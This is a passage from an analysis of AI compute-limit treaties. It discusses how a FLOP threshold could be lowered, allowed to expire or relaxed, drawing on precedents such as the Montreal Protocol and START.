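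One compromise is to let a majority decide but allow dissenters to opt out. The International Whaling Commission works this way, and Norway still hunts whales commercially because it objected to the 1982 moratorium. Opt-outs would make a lower FLOP threshold easier to adopt, but the governments with the largest training programmes would be the most likely to use them.

Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule does make the threshold hard to raise, but an unchanged threshold becomes looser over time, so a government that wants looser limits can get them by vetoing every reduction. Consensus would protect the limit's purpose only if the threshold fell by default.

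### Automatic schedules

A treaty could include a schedule for lowering the cap, which the parties would accept at signature. If the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP fell threefold every year, it would be about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell threefold every year, the permitted capability would stay the same. If it fell sixfold every year, a run at the cap after three years would achieve what required eight times the original cap at signature, compared with 216 times under a fixed cap. A party that wanted a higher number would have to persuade the others, so a veto would favour the stricter limit.

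The Montreal Protocol combined a schedule with adjustments. Its original text required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. An adjustment in 1990 replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the deadline forward to 1996. The 1990 adjustment took effect in March 1991, just over eight months after the parties agreed on it, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The parties could tighten the schedule as they learned more, and if they had failed to agree, the earlier reductions would still have applied.

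A schedule for lowering a FLOP cap can't continue to zero, as a CFC schedule can, because the cap soon reaches levels that inspectors can't monitor. The hardware limit in the MIRI draft would have to fall along with the cap, and if it fell by two-thirds each year, it would be less than one H100 after three years. A downward schedule can therefore give the parties a few years, but after that they would need another way to limit dangerous models.

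### Expiry, exit and relaxation

An expiry date forces the parties to reconsider the number. The 1991 START treaty had a 15-year term that could be extended. Its 2010 successor, New START, had a ten-year term that could be extended once by up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. An expiry date gives the most bargaining power to the government that minds losing the treaty least, since that government only has to refuse an extension.

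Most proposals for limiting AI assume that the limits will eventually loosen or end. Finke calls a condition for raising the compute limit a "relaxation condition". Finke surveys treaties including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and none of them states what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit provisions mainly cover states that want to leave early.

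Finke grades possible conditions by how well they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Developers could also spend the final year preparing enormous runs for the day after expiry. Raising the threshold a little every day would give them less reason to do so. An increase of half a per cent a day would raise it about sixfold in a year, in addition to any gain from better methods.

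The parties could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents. But somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and safe use of today's models is weak evidence about stronger ones. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's preparedness the most accurate condition, but it is harder to verify than a date. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful output. In one case Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days. Parties that had raised the limit after the first result would have done so too early.

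Finke therefore recommends deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the limits. The agreement would last five years, during which an organisation created at the start would propose conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives researchers time to learn what a good condition would be, but it also makes it easy for a government that dislikes every proposal to let the agreement end. The compute limit would need its own revision procedure in the meantime, because with efficiency improving sixfold a year, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the equivalent of almost 8 × 10²⁷ after five years.

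A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a very large data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the parties would have time to leave and stay ahead. Finke's terms don't include the MIRI draft's requirement to give up large chip clusters, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the old cap within hours of the notice period ending. If no outside country could build advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was fairly successful. No party could leave that treaty before the end of 1936, but Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone as soon as withdrawal was allowed.
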